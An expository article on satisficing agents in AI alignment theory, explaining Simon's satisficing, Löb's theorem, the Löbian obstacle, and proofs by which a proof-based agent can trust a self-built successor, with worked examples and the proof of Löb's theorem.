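# Satisficing agents and the proofs that they can trust their successors

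## Satisficers, maximisers and the problem of trusting a successor

A satisficer takes any action it can show to meet a fixed standard, without looking for the best one. A maximiser takes the available action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The distinction began in the study of human choice. It later became important in the theory of artificial agents because of the question of what grounds an agent could have for trusting its successor. The successor may be a new agent that the original agent, called the predecessor, builds to carry on its work, or it may be the predecessor's own later self after it rewrites its program. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the question a mathematical form in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Most of the early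 proofs that a predecessor can have such grounds were about satisficers.

### Good enough and best

Satisficing comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in his day described a chooser who ranks every outcome consistently and has the skill to calculate which alternative leads to the highest point on the ranking. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a paper of 1955, objected that there was no evidence of anyone performing these computations in real choices of any complexity. He offered a simpler procedure. Let V(s) be the pay-off of an outcome s, and let it take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The chooser looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, and then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set. If the search succeeds, a satisfactory outcome is assured. (The word "satisfice"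 does not occur in the paper. Simon used it in print a year later.)

Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable. Offers of 16,000 and 25,000 dollars are both satisfactory, and the obvious objection is that any sane seller prefers the larger one. Simon replied that the offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also replied that money beyond a certain sum may add so little to the seller's satisfaction that two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, approximate the whole scale fairly well.

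Satisficing can save an enormous amount of computation. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player who needs only a "good" move, rather than the "best" one, can examine far fewer. Simon looked for clearly won positions and checked whether a candidate move led to one whatever the opponent replied, which took fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions.

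Satisficing does not guarantee that a satisfactory action exists, or that there is only one. Simon dealt with both problems by letting the standard change. A chooser who easily finds satisfactory options raises the aspiration level, and one who finds none lowers it. Satisficers in the literature on self-modification instead have a fixed standard, and an agent that cannot show that any action meets it does nothing and accepts some harmless default.

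A small example shows exactly how satisficing differs from maximising. Suppose an agent has a threshold of 20 and can take action a, worth 12, action b, worth 22, or action c, worth 35.

- The satisficer may take any x with V(x) ≥ 20, which means b or c.
- The maximiser must take the x for which V(x) is largest, which means c.

Even full knowledge of this satisficer's standard is not enough to predict whether it will take b or c, because the choice also depends on something else, such as the order in which it examines the options. Simon made the same observation about a chess player who finds a forced mate and plays it without checking for others. Since no theory predicted the order in which the player would search, none predicted which mate the player would choose.

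For what follows, the more important difference is in what the two agents have to know. To take b, the satisficer only needs to know that V(b) ≥ 20. To take c, the maximiser needs to know that V(c) ≥ V(a), that V(c) ≥ V(b), and that a, b and c are the only actions available. If we add an action d of unknown value, the satisficer can still justify b, but the maximiser can't justify c until it learns that V(c) ≥ V(d). Simon compared this to linear programming, where testing whether a plan satisfies a list of inequalities is a different computation from finding the best plan that does. The satisficer's threshold is just one more inequality to test, so adding it doesn't require finding the best plan.

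Satisficers can differ in how they handle uncertainty. Let c be a gamble that yields 60 or 10 with equal probability. Its expected utility is still 35, so the maximiser still takes it. A satisficer that strictly follows Simon's procedure must refuse, since one possible outcome is below 20. A satisficer that applies its threshold to the average may accept. A proof about an agent that requires a guaranteed result therefore does not automatically apply to one that requires only an expected result.

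### Trusting an agent whose actions one cannot foresee

Suppose the agent can also build a successor and let it choose among a, b and c. The value of doing so depends on what the successor then does. A successor with a garbled goal might choose a, or something far worse that the predecessor never considered. An agent that edits its own code runs the same risk, and if a careless edit damages its goal, its later self will have no motive to repair it.

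*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, compares building a successor to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party delegates work to another. The predecessor starts with all the power, because it decides exactly what the successor will be, but the successor ends up more intelligent. Delegation is difficult because the predecessor may not understand its own goals well enough to write them out in full, and because the successor is meant to learn things and use skills that the predecessor lacks. Demski and Garrabrant also argue that building another agent and remaining the same agent are fundamentally the same problem, since an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment.

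If the predecessor works out that the successor will choose c, then building the successor is worth 35 and no question of trust arises. But the predecessor has then already done the thinking it wanted a successor to do. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, argues more generally that an agent that could predict the actions of its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. For a proof to be acceptable, the predecessor must therefore be able to justify its trust without knowing which actions the successor will take.

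People regularly have good reason to trust decisions they cannot predict in detail. *Vingean reflection*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make against him, or how he would answer them. But they knew how the program searched the tree of possible continuations, which gave them good grounds for the abstract belief that it would play to win, and play well. Demski and Garrabrant give the more everyday example of a driver who plans a route before visiting a new city but leaves the individual steps for a later self to work out.

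In logical terms, a predecessor may reason "for every action x, if the successor takes x, then x is satisfactory", but not "the successor will take b, and b is satisfactory". The successor's action appears in the permitted statement only as a variable under the quantifier "for every", which is the form Arbital gives for the principle in the mathematical theory. In the small case above, the predecessor can establish the general claim if it knows that the successor takes only actions worth at least 20. It need not know whether the result will be worth 22 or 35.

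The mathematical theory concerns designs that "tile", meaning that an agent with the design approves successors that share it, or sees no gain in changing it. The term comes from floor tiles, which repeat across a plane as the design repeats over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes the idea more precise by dividing an agent's life into moments, each with a single decision. One moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other, and a set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones. Such a claim always refers to a particular range of possible modifications, so an agent that wants none of them might still want one outside that range.

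The approval half of the definition applies to a satisficer, which may build any successor it can show to be good enough. A maximiser needs the other half, seeing no gain in any change, because it abandons its present design as soon as it expects more from another.

Tiling is not automatic. Demski and Garrabrant mention the quantiliser, an agent that guards against optimising too hard by choosing at random from, say, the top one per cent of a trusted set of actions. The design is appealing for safety, but a quantiliser has no special reason to keep that restraint when it improves itself or builds something new. A designer also usually cannot show that one desirable property tiles by itself. Demski and colleagues point out that the argument for its survival will rely on other properties of the agent, which must also survive.

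### Provability and Löb's theorem

According to *Tiling Agents*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's glossary, when an agent that reasons by logic shares the same axioms as its successor, its trust in the successor comes from a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true.

Let T be a formal theory, that is, a set of axioms together with rules for deriving sentences from them. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. For a sentence φ, write

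T ⊢ φ

for "T proves φ". This is a remark about T, made from outside it. Write

□φ

for "there is a proof of φ in T". This is a sentence in T's own language. Arithmetic can express it because a proof is a finite string of symbols, a number can encode any such string, and the question whether a given number encodes a correct proof of φ is then a question of arithmetic.

Most mistakes in this subject begin with confusing T ⊢ φ and □φ. If T ⊢ φ, then also T ⊢ □φ, because T is strong enough to check any written proof. The sentence □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who relies on T believes this for every φ. An agent that relies on a successor's proofs needs it too, to get from "the successor has a proof that this action is satisfactory" to "this action is satisfactory". In 1955, the logician Martin Löb settled whether T itself can prove □φ → φ.

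Löb's theorem says that if T can prove "a proof of φ would make φ true", then T can prove φ outright. In symbols:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The theorem holds for Peano arithmetic and for any theory that extends it with a list of axioms a computer could generate. T can also prove a version of the theorem about itself, and this is the form in which Demski and Garrabrant give it:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

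Löb's theorem implies that T can prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves. For any sentence that T leaves open, T therefore cannot prove in advance that a proof of it would be trustworthy. The theorem causes problems for agents that reason in the same way as their successors. Those problems and the theorem's proof need separate treatment.

Demski and Garrabrant use a toy problem to show how Löb's theorem can lead an agent that reasons about its own choices to make the worse one. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it knows its own program. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let φ be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Suppose there is a proof of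 φ. Then the agent, given enough time, finds it and takes the five. It gets 5, so the first half of φ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. So a proof of φ would make φ true. The agent's theory can formalise this argument, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it then also proves φ, and so the agent takes the five.

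Every step in that argument is valid, and every sentence the agent proved is true. The problem is the half of φ about the bill the agent leaves on the table. A comparison between actions always includes claims about actions the agent does not take, and those claims can be vacuously true. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 would find the outcome acceptable. It relies on the claim about the action it takes, and if that claim is true, it gets what it expected.

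### Why the first results were about satisficers

In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the results so far covered only limited kinds of decision procedure, "such as satisficers aiming for a threshold of acceptability". They wanted results for more useful procedures, under weaker assumptions.

The limitation was closely related to the Vingean principle. Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of maximising, assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant observe that for such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing exactly which policy its future self will follow, so the question of trust does not arise. According to MIRI, Fallenstein and Soares had made the same complaint about expected utility maximisation four years earlier, and gave it as their reason for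 turning to agents that use formal proofs. They used formal proof as the best available model of reasoning about something in the abstract, without working through its details, and did not suppose that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on such proofs.

Once the agents reason by proof, a threshold is the natural standard to give them. A proof establishes a sentence, and "this action meets the standard" is one sentence about one action. "This action is the best" is a claim about every alternative, including all the successors the agent might have built and did not, and the five-and-ten problem shows how treacherous proofs about unchosen alternatives can be. (There is a halfway house, meliorising, in which an agent switches to a new plan whenever it can show the new one to be better than its current one.)

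Trusting a successor was a hard problem even for satisficers. Demski and Garrabrant describe two failures that are hard to avoid together. The first is the Löbian obstacle, in which agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent. Agents that trust their future selves without any reason can be consistent, but they can still go wrong. In the procrastination paradox, for instance, they put a task off forever because they can always do it later.

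The assessment of 2019 now needs a qualification. Stuart Armstrong pointed out as early as 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. In 2025 Demski and colleagues offered basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They call these results "mathematical sketches" and present them as preliminary. The results depend on substantial assumptions about the agent and its environment. The main theorem assumes logical omniscience, the same assumption that had led the field to move from maximisers to proof-based satisficers. A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, sets out to weaken that assumption.

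## How a satisficer proves that its successor is safe to build

Demski and colleagues describe the agents in the early work on tiling as "logical agents which must prove that their actions achieve some criteria". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains a short argument by which such an agent can approve a successor without foreseeing its actions. One step assumes that the successor's proofs are sound, and in its plain form this step fails because of Löb's theorem. The other steps are still worth learning exactly, because it is hard to judge a repair without knowing the failed step's role in the argument.

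### The criterion of action and the null outcome

The agents have a goal G that an outcome either satisfies or does not, much like Simon's pay-off function with its two values. They reason in a formal theory, and they may take an action only after proving that it meets a fixed condition, the criterion of action. Write do(b) for the sentence "the agent takes action b". The simplest criterion for b is then a proof of

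do(b) → G.

Proving this conditional does not commit the agent to b. It only shows that the goal will follow if the agent takes b.

An agent under this rule may find no proof, and then it does nothing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the result of doing nothing the null outcome and write it ∅. The null outcome does not satisfy G, but it is harmless, and the agent prefers it to the outcomes in which something has gone wrong. The criterion they need for agents that build other agents is

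do(b) → (∅ ∨ G),

or in words, "if the agent takes b, the result is either the null outcome or the goal". This looks like a concession, since it permits actions that accomplish nothing. The reason for it is that a predecessor can usually show only that its successor will succeed or do nothing. It can't show that the successor will succeed, because that would require showing that the successor's search for a proof will turn something up.

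Building a successor is an action like any other and falls under the same criterion. If "build" is the name of that action, the predecessor may take it once it has proved

do(build) → (∅ ∨ G).

### The proof line by line

The successor chooses from a set of actions, Acts₀, and reasons in a theory T₀. The notation □₀φ means "there is a proof of φ in T₀". The predecessor reasons in a theory T₁, and T₁ must prove each of the following sentences.

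1. From the successor's design: do(build) → for every b in Acts₀, do(b) → □₀(do(b) → (∅ ∨ G))
2. From the soundness of T₀: for every b in Acts₀, □₀(do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)) → (do(b) → (∅ ∨ G))
3. From lines 1 and 2: do(build) → for every b in Acts₀, do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)
4. From the harmlessness of inaction: do(build) → ((for every b in Acts₀, not do(b)) → ∅)
5. From lines 3 and 4: do(build) → (∅ ∨ G)

The predecessor derives line 1 by reading the successor's program. Suppose the program signals the motors only after a proof checker has accepted a proof about that action. Then every action the successor takes has an accepted proof. The predecessor can see this without running the program, and without knowing which action the successor will choose or what the proof will look like.

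Line 1 establishes only that the successor has a proof of safety for any action it takes. The predecessor also needs to know that the action will in fact be safe. If T₀ contained a false axiom, the successor could satisfy line 1 and still take a disastrous action, because it could have a valid proof that the action achieves G.

Line 2 closes that gap. It comes from the soundness schema of T₀, which consists of the sentences □₀φ → φ for every φ. The predecessor needs only the instances in which φ has the form do(b) → (∅ ∨ G). Even these instances are too strong when T₀ and T₁ are the same theory, because by Löb's theorem T₁ would then prove that every action in Acts₀ is acceptable.

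To derive line 3, take any b and suppose the successor takes it. By line 1, there is a proof in T₀ that b meets the criterion. By line 2, b meets the criterion, so do(b) → (∅ ∨ G) is true. Since the successor takes b, ∅ ∨ G follows. b was arbitrary, so the result holds for every b.

Line 4 is a claim about the environment, so the predecessor has to establish it separately for each one. It fails when an agent is in charge of a falling aircraft, because such an agent has no harmless way of doing nothing.

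Line 5 follows by cases. If the successor takes some action, line 3 gives ∅ ∨ G. If it takes none, line 4 gives ∅, which implies ∅ ∨ G.

Line 5 is the criterion of action with "build" in place of b, so the predecessor may build the successor. An earlier agent deciding whether to build the predecessor can go through the same five lines, with the predecessor in the successor's role. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore number their agents backwards, so that A⁰ is the last agent, A¹ builds A⁰, and A² builds A¹.

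This repetition is why the null outcome has to be in the criterion from the start. If the criterion were G alone, the first three lines would hold with G in place of ∅ ∨ G, but the last would still end in ∅ ∨ G, because the successor might do nothing. That conclusion is weaker than G, so an agent that required G could not act on it. An agent with the criterion ∅ ∨ G could build one that required G, but the second agent could build a successor only if it could prove that the successor would succeed.

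A designer could also give self-modification its own rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent that distinguishes external actions, which change the world, from internal actions, which change the agent. An external action requires a proof that it achieves G. An internal action requires a proof that the modified agent will take only actions it has proved to meet this same two-part rule. The predecessor then never has to infer "the action is good" from "the successor has a proof", so it doesn't need line 2 and avoids the Löbian obstacle.

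This rule depends on a boundary between the agent and the world. Attaching a new processor crosses that boundary, so it is unclear which half of the rule should apply. An agent forbidden to change itself in some way might also be free to build an external device that makes the change for it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want agents to regard themselves as part of the world, and therefore to apply a single criterion to all their actions.

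### The two registers

In an example small enough to check by hand, two registers start at 0. If they end with a sum of 8 and a product of 12 (G), the pay-off is 20 dollars. If both are still untouched at the end (∅), the pay-off is zero. Any other result costs 1,000 dollars.

Suppose the predecessor has not solved the problem and is considering a successor that will try. The successor might call the numbers x and 8 − x, so that x(8 − x) = 12, or x² − 8x + 12 = 0. This factors as (x − 2)(x − 6) = 0, so the numbers are 2 and 6. The successor's justification for acting doesn't depend on how it found them. To prove that writing 2 and 6 achieves G, it needs only 2 + 6 = 8, 2 × 6 = 12, and an axiom that a register holds whatever number the agent writes to it.

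The predecessor can apply the five lines before any of this happens. The program writes to the registers only when it has a proof that the result will be acceptable, so if its proofs are sound, whatever it writes will be acceptable. If it writes nothing, the registers stay at 0. The pay-off will therefore be either 0 or 20 dollars, and the predecessor knows without solving the equation that it will not lose 1,000 dollars. It does not know which register will hold the 2 and which the 6, since both arrangements meet the standard.

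The penalty makes the proof worth having. Nine ordered pairs of non-negative whole numbers add up to 8, and only two of them have a product of 12. A successor that picked one of the nine at random would lose about 773 dollars on average. Someone acting on a guess would need to be more than 98 per cent sure of it to break even.

The example also shows how line 4 can fail. Suppose another process will write a 1 into the first register at noon unless the successor intervenes. Doing nothing would then cost 1,000 dollars. The successor's program and proofs are as good as before, but the predecessor can no longer show that building the successor leads to ∅ ∨ G, because it can't rule out that the successor will fail to find a proof in time.

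### Why a threshold makes the proof short

The predecessor can reuse the proposition in the successor's proof, ∅ ∨ G, without changing it. The successor's proof is about writing numbers to registers and the predecessor's is about building a machine, but both end in the same claim about the outcome. A proof that an action is the best one available would be harder to reuse. The successor would show that b is the best of its own actions, but the predecessor would have to show that building this successor is the best of a different set of actions, which includes building other successors.

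A threshold also lets an agent evaluate each action separately, so the predecessor can approve this successor without considering others it might have built.

The five lines satisfy the Vingean principle because b appears in them only under "for every". A threshold suits this principle because a predecessor can prove that every action its successor takes will be good enough without knowing which actions it will take. To rank two successors, a predecessor would need some idea of how much each would achieve, which it could not learn by reading their proof checkers.

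Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had a further reason for working with satisficers, which is that logical implication is monotonic. Adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a set of premises Γ proves φ, then Γ together with any further sentence ψ still proves φ:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ, ψ ⊢ φ.

A predecessor expects its successor to learn many things that the predecessor doesn't know. If the successor has proved that writing 2 and 6 achieves G, nothing it later learns about the registers, or about anything else, can invalidate that proof. The predecessor therefore doesn't have to anticipate what the successor will learn. An argument about expected utility, however, has to account for the possibility that new evidence will change the probabilities and make a good bet bad.

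Monotonicity guarantees that a proof remains valid when axioms are added, but not that the axioms are true. Suppose the first register has a fault and always stores one more than the number written to it. The successor proves from its axioms that writing 2 and 6 achieves G, but the registers end at 3 and 6, and the 1,000 dollars are lost. Learning about the fault beforehand would not help an agent that only added the new fact to its axioms. The old proof would remain valid, and the axioms would now contradict one another. In classical logic, contradictory axioms prove every sentence, including the sentence that every action achieves G. An agent that learns from experience therefore needs axioms that do not rule out anything it might discover.

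### The suggester and the verifier

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use this difference to divide an agent into two parts. The suggester, Σ, searches for actions and for proofs that those actions meet the criterion. The verifier, Δ, checks each proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid. The verifier can be a short program that applies fixed rules to one line of a proof at a time, even if the suggester is large and clever and may work by methods that nobody understands.

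With this division, the predecessor can establish line 1 by checking only the verifier, Δ. If Δ blocks every action that lacks a valid proof, then every action the successor takes has a valid proof, whatever the suggester, Σ, is like. The predecessor can therefore approve a successor whose suggester is quite different from its own and far more capable.

A faulty or even hostile suggester might submit an invalid proof, which the verifier will reject. It might withhold a valid proof, in which case the agent does nothing and the result is ∅. Its only other option is to submit a valid proof while concealing a relevant fact, but it gains nothing by this because proof is monotonic. If the verifier's own premises prove that the action meets the criterion, they would still prove it with the concealed fact added.

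A hostile suggester still has some influence, because when several actions meet the criterion, it decides which of them the verifier sees. The verifier can guarantee only that the chosen action meets the criterion, so anything a designer cares about that is missing from ∅ ∨ G is left to the suggester.

### A fallback policy in place of the null outcome

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) repeated the proof for agents of this two-part kind in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent makes one observation o from a finite set O and then chooses one action a from a finite set A. The action includes what the agent does to the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the internal state it leaves itself in, so keeping its code unchanged is as much a choice as rewriting it. The function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of taking a after observing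 o, as a number between 0 and 1. The agent never has to compute this number, because it needs only a definition of the function to prove things about it.

Instead of a null outcome there is a fallback policy f, which supplies a default action f(o) for every observation. Their example is "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester receives o and returns either an error or an action a, together with a proof in a theory T of the inequality

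EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

If the proof is valid, the agent takes a; otherwise, it takes f(o). Because the criterion is now a comparison with a default, the agent is a melioriser, not strictly a satisficer with a fixed standard. But the inequality is still a single sentence about one proposed action, and the agent does not need to know what else it could have done.

Now let a be the action in which the agent rewrites itself, so that it will respond to its next observation o′ using a new policy π′. The new policy has its own suggester, verifier and fallback policy f′. To justify the rewrite, T has to prove the inequality above for this a. Fallenstein and Soares derive the inequality from three claims.

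- The expected utility of the rewrite is an average over what may happen next: EU(o, a) = P′(∗)·EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′)·EU′(o′, π′(o′)), where the sum runs over all o′ in O.
- If the successor always used its new fallback f′, this average would be at least EU(o, f(o)).
- For every o′, the successor's actual choice is at least as good as its fallback: EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

P′(o′) is the probability that the agent will next observe o′. The symbol ∗ stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, after which it no longer makes sense to describe the agent as observing and then acting. EU′(∗) is the expected utility in that case.

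For example, suppose a breakdown has probability 0.1 and utility 0.2. There are two other possible observations, each with probability 0.45, and the new fallback is worth 0.6 after either. A successor that always fell back would have an expected utility of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56. If the old fallback is worth 0.5, the rewrite passes. The successor may do much better than 0.56, but the predecessor doesn't need to know how much better or what the successor will do.

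The same reasoning as before shows that the successor does at least as well as its own fallback. T can prove from the successor's code that, for every o′, the successor either has a proof that its action is at least as good as f′(o′) or takes f′(o′) itself. In the first case, the action is at least as good by the soundness assumption, and in the second, it is the fallback action, so the two are equally good.

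The proof depends on the fallback as well as the verifier. A successor with an excellent suggester but a worse default action may well be an improvement, but this argument can't justify building it, because the comparison with the old fallback fails. The old fallback also needs to be simple. If it were "carry on as a suggester-verifier agent", the design would essentially be Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that it should. Fallenstein and Soares warn that it would then be very difficult for the suggester ever to prove its inequality. The right-hand side would depend on everything the present agent might go on to prove and do, which the agent can't foresee.

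The argument also requires T to prove the first two claims about the environment. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showed that an agent can prove these claims when the environment is a causal graph with a particular structure. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. He translated the proof into these terms and simplified the conditions under which a designer can construct a meliorising agent that tiles.

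### Successors with sensors of their own

In the register example, the successor acts on axioms that the predecessor could have used too, but a successor with sensors also acts on facts that its predecessor never learns. Suppose the required sum and product appear on a display that only the successor can see. Whether writing 2 and 6 achieves G then depends on the display, so from its axioms alone the successor can prove only that G follows if the display shows 8 and 12 and it writes 2 and 6.

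Yudkowsky and Herreshoff change the criterion accordingly. Let s be the sentence that describes what the sensors currently show. The successor may take b if it can prove

(s ∧ do(b)) → (∅ ∨ G).

The predecessor now also needs to know that, by design, the successor accepts s only when the sensors are in the state that s describes. The rest of the argument is unchanged. If the successor takes b, it has a proof of the new conditional, which is therefore true by soundness. Since s is also true and the successor does take b, ∅ ∨ G follows.

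In this form, the predecessor has to establish its trust for every possible combination of sensor readings, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Twenty sensors that each report yes or no can produce more than a million combinations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the predecessor to be able to use a single argument, covering every combination, to conclude that the sensors add only true sentences to the successor's axioms and that whatever the successor derives from true sentences will be true.

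This turns out to be expensive to formalise. The predecessor is no longer trusting a fixed theory. It is trusting T₀ together with any true sentences that the sensors may add, so it has to be able to speak in general about which sentences are true of the environment. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do this in set theory, where one can define what it means for a sentence to hold in a given structure. They introduce a set τ, the "territory", as a model of the environment, and express the predecessor's trust as

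do(build) → for every φ, (τ ⊨ "the successor believes φ") → (τ ⊨ φ),

where τ ⊨ φ means that φ holds in τ. The predecessor has to keep track of two representations here, its own and the successor's. A programmer does something similar when she thinks of a customer, knows that her program has a record for that customer, and remembers that the two correspond.

An agent that reasons this way needs the full strength of ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent that builds it must also assume that ZF has a model, and in general each agent must be logically stronger than the successor it trusts. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that one of their repairs for the Löbian obstacle would probably remove this requirement too, but they did not write out a proof.

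Fallenstein and Soares avoid the exponential growth by quantifying over observations as well as actions. Their soundness assumption covers all pairs (o′, a′) at once, so the predecessor needs only one general statement, however many observations are possible. This requires both agents to share a set O of possible observations that is fixed in advance. The successor can therefore observe things its predecessor did not, but only things in O.

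## Why an agent cannot trust its own proofs in general

When the satisficer and its successor reason in the same theory, Löb's theorem blocks the second line of the satisficer's proof, which assumes that the successor's proofs are sound. Several attempts to avoid this obstacle fail because the argument in the theorem's short proof also applies to them.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Gödel had shown that a sentence asserting its own unprovability is unprovable in a theory T such as Peano arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this work inspired Leon Henkin to ask in 1952 about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Löb answered that T can prove it. Such a sentence φ is equivalent in T to □φ, so T proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem T proves φ.

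The proof needs three facts about provability in T.

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ, because T can check any written proof.
- T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ together make a proof of ψ.
- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ, because T can itself prove that it is able to check proofs.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's method of diagonalisation gives, for any φ, a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

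Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). This is how we constructed ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). Line 1 is a theorem, so T can prove that its left-to-right half has a proof.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). By the second fact, a proof of ψ would supply a proof of □ψ → φ.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). This applies the second fact again, to the right-hand side of line 3.
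5. □ψ → □φ. By the third fact, □ψ already implies □□ψ, so line 4 no longer needs □□ψ as a separate condition.
6. □ψ → φ. This combines line 5 with the supposition that □φ → φ, which the proof uses nowhere else.
7. ψ. Line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
8. □ψ. Line 7 is a theorem, so by the first fact T proves that it has a proof.
9. φ. This follows from lines 6 and 8.

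The theorem applies to every sentence φ. If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. The theorem then implies that T can prove this claim only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The line that fails

Suppose both agents reason in T, and let X(b) stand for do(b) → (∅ ∨ G), the sentence an agent must prove before it takes action b. The second line of the satisficer's proof is then □X(b) → X(b), for every b in the successor's set of actions. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this line, it also proves X(b) for every such action, good or bad.

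In the register example, writing 3 and 5 gives the right sum but a product of 15, which costs 1,000 dollars. A theory that contained the second line would still prove, without any arithmetic, that writing 3 and 5 is acceptable. The successor reasons in the same theory, so its suggester could find this proof, its verifier would pass it, and the money would be lost. The predecessor therefore can't simply add the missing assumption as an axiom, because that would make the proofs unreliable even if they were reliable before.

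The Löbian obstacle prevents the predecessor from accepting in advance whatever the successor may prove. The predecessor can still check the lines of a written proof of X(b) and accept X(b).

Two agents with different theories can't solve the problem by trusting each other. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, point out that consistent theories cannot form a circle in which each proves the next one consistent. Otherwise, the first theory could combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

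### Successors with weaker theories

The predecessor can still trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ together with the soundness schema for T₀. An agent that uses T₁ can derive the second line for a successor that uses T₀. Löb's theorem does not apply because the □ in that line refers to proofs in T₀, not T₁. Adding the soundness schema for T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can build a successor that uses T₄, and each later agent must also build a successor with a weaker theory than its own. After five constructions, the newest agent uses Peano arithmetic and can trust only successors that use a weaker theory than that.

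Starting infinitely high in the sequence of theories doesn't help. Let T_ω be the theory that contains the soundness schemas for T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent with T_ω can trust a successor with any of these theories, but it has to choose one. If it chooses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, a million constructions remain before the agents reach Peano arithmetic. An agent with the next theory up, T_ω₊₁, can pass T_ω to its successor, but this only delays the choice by one generation.

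Ordinals extend counting past the infinite, to ω, ω + 1, and eventually ω + ω and beyond. For suitable ordinals α, the theory T_α is Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schemas of every T_β with β less than α. Each successor agent's ordinal must be smaller than its predecessor's, and any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so the chain of agents must end too. A higher starting ordinal allows a longer chain, and even lets the agents put off deciding how long it will be.

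A theorem in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) limits sequences of theories outside this hierarchy. It concerns sentences of the form "for every set of whole numbers, …", followed by a claim about whole numbers. One theory ranks below another if the second proves that all of the first's theorems of this form are true. No infinite sequence of theories can descend in this ranking if they all extend a standard base theory, ACA₀, and really are sound for these sentences. A chain of agents using such theories must therefore end if each agent proves this kind of soundness for its successor's theory.

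### What each successor loses

Goodstein sequences show what can be lost in a single step down. To form one, write a whole number as a sum of powers of 2, with any exponents also written this way. Replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. The sequence that starts from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If the sequence starts from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26. Since 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, the term after that is 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41. The sequence continues 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time, but it eventually reaches 0. The number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

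Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Let E(n) be the sentence "the sequence starting from n reaches 0". Peano arithmetic proves E(3), E(4) and every other individual case, since a long enough calculation settles each one. It even proves that it can do this:

T₀ ⊢ for every n, □₀E(n).

But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic does not prove "for every n, E(n)".

T₁ does prove it if the soundness schema has the quantified form that the satisficer's proof uses. T₁ then contains the axiom "for every n, □₀E(n) → E(n)", which together with the sentence above implies "for every n, E(n)". An agent that uses T₁ therefore loses this theorem when it hands over to a successor that uses T₀.

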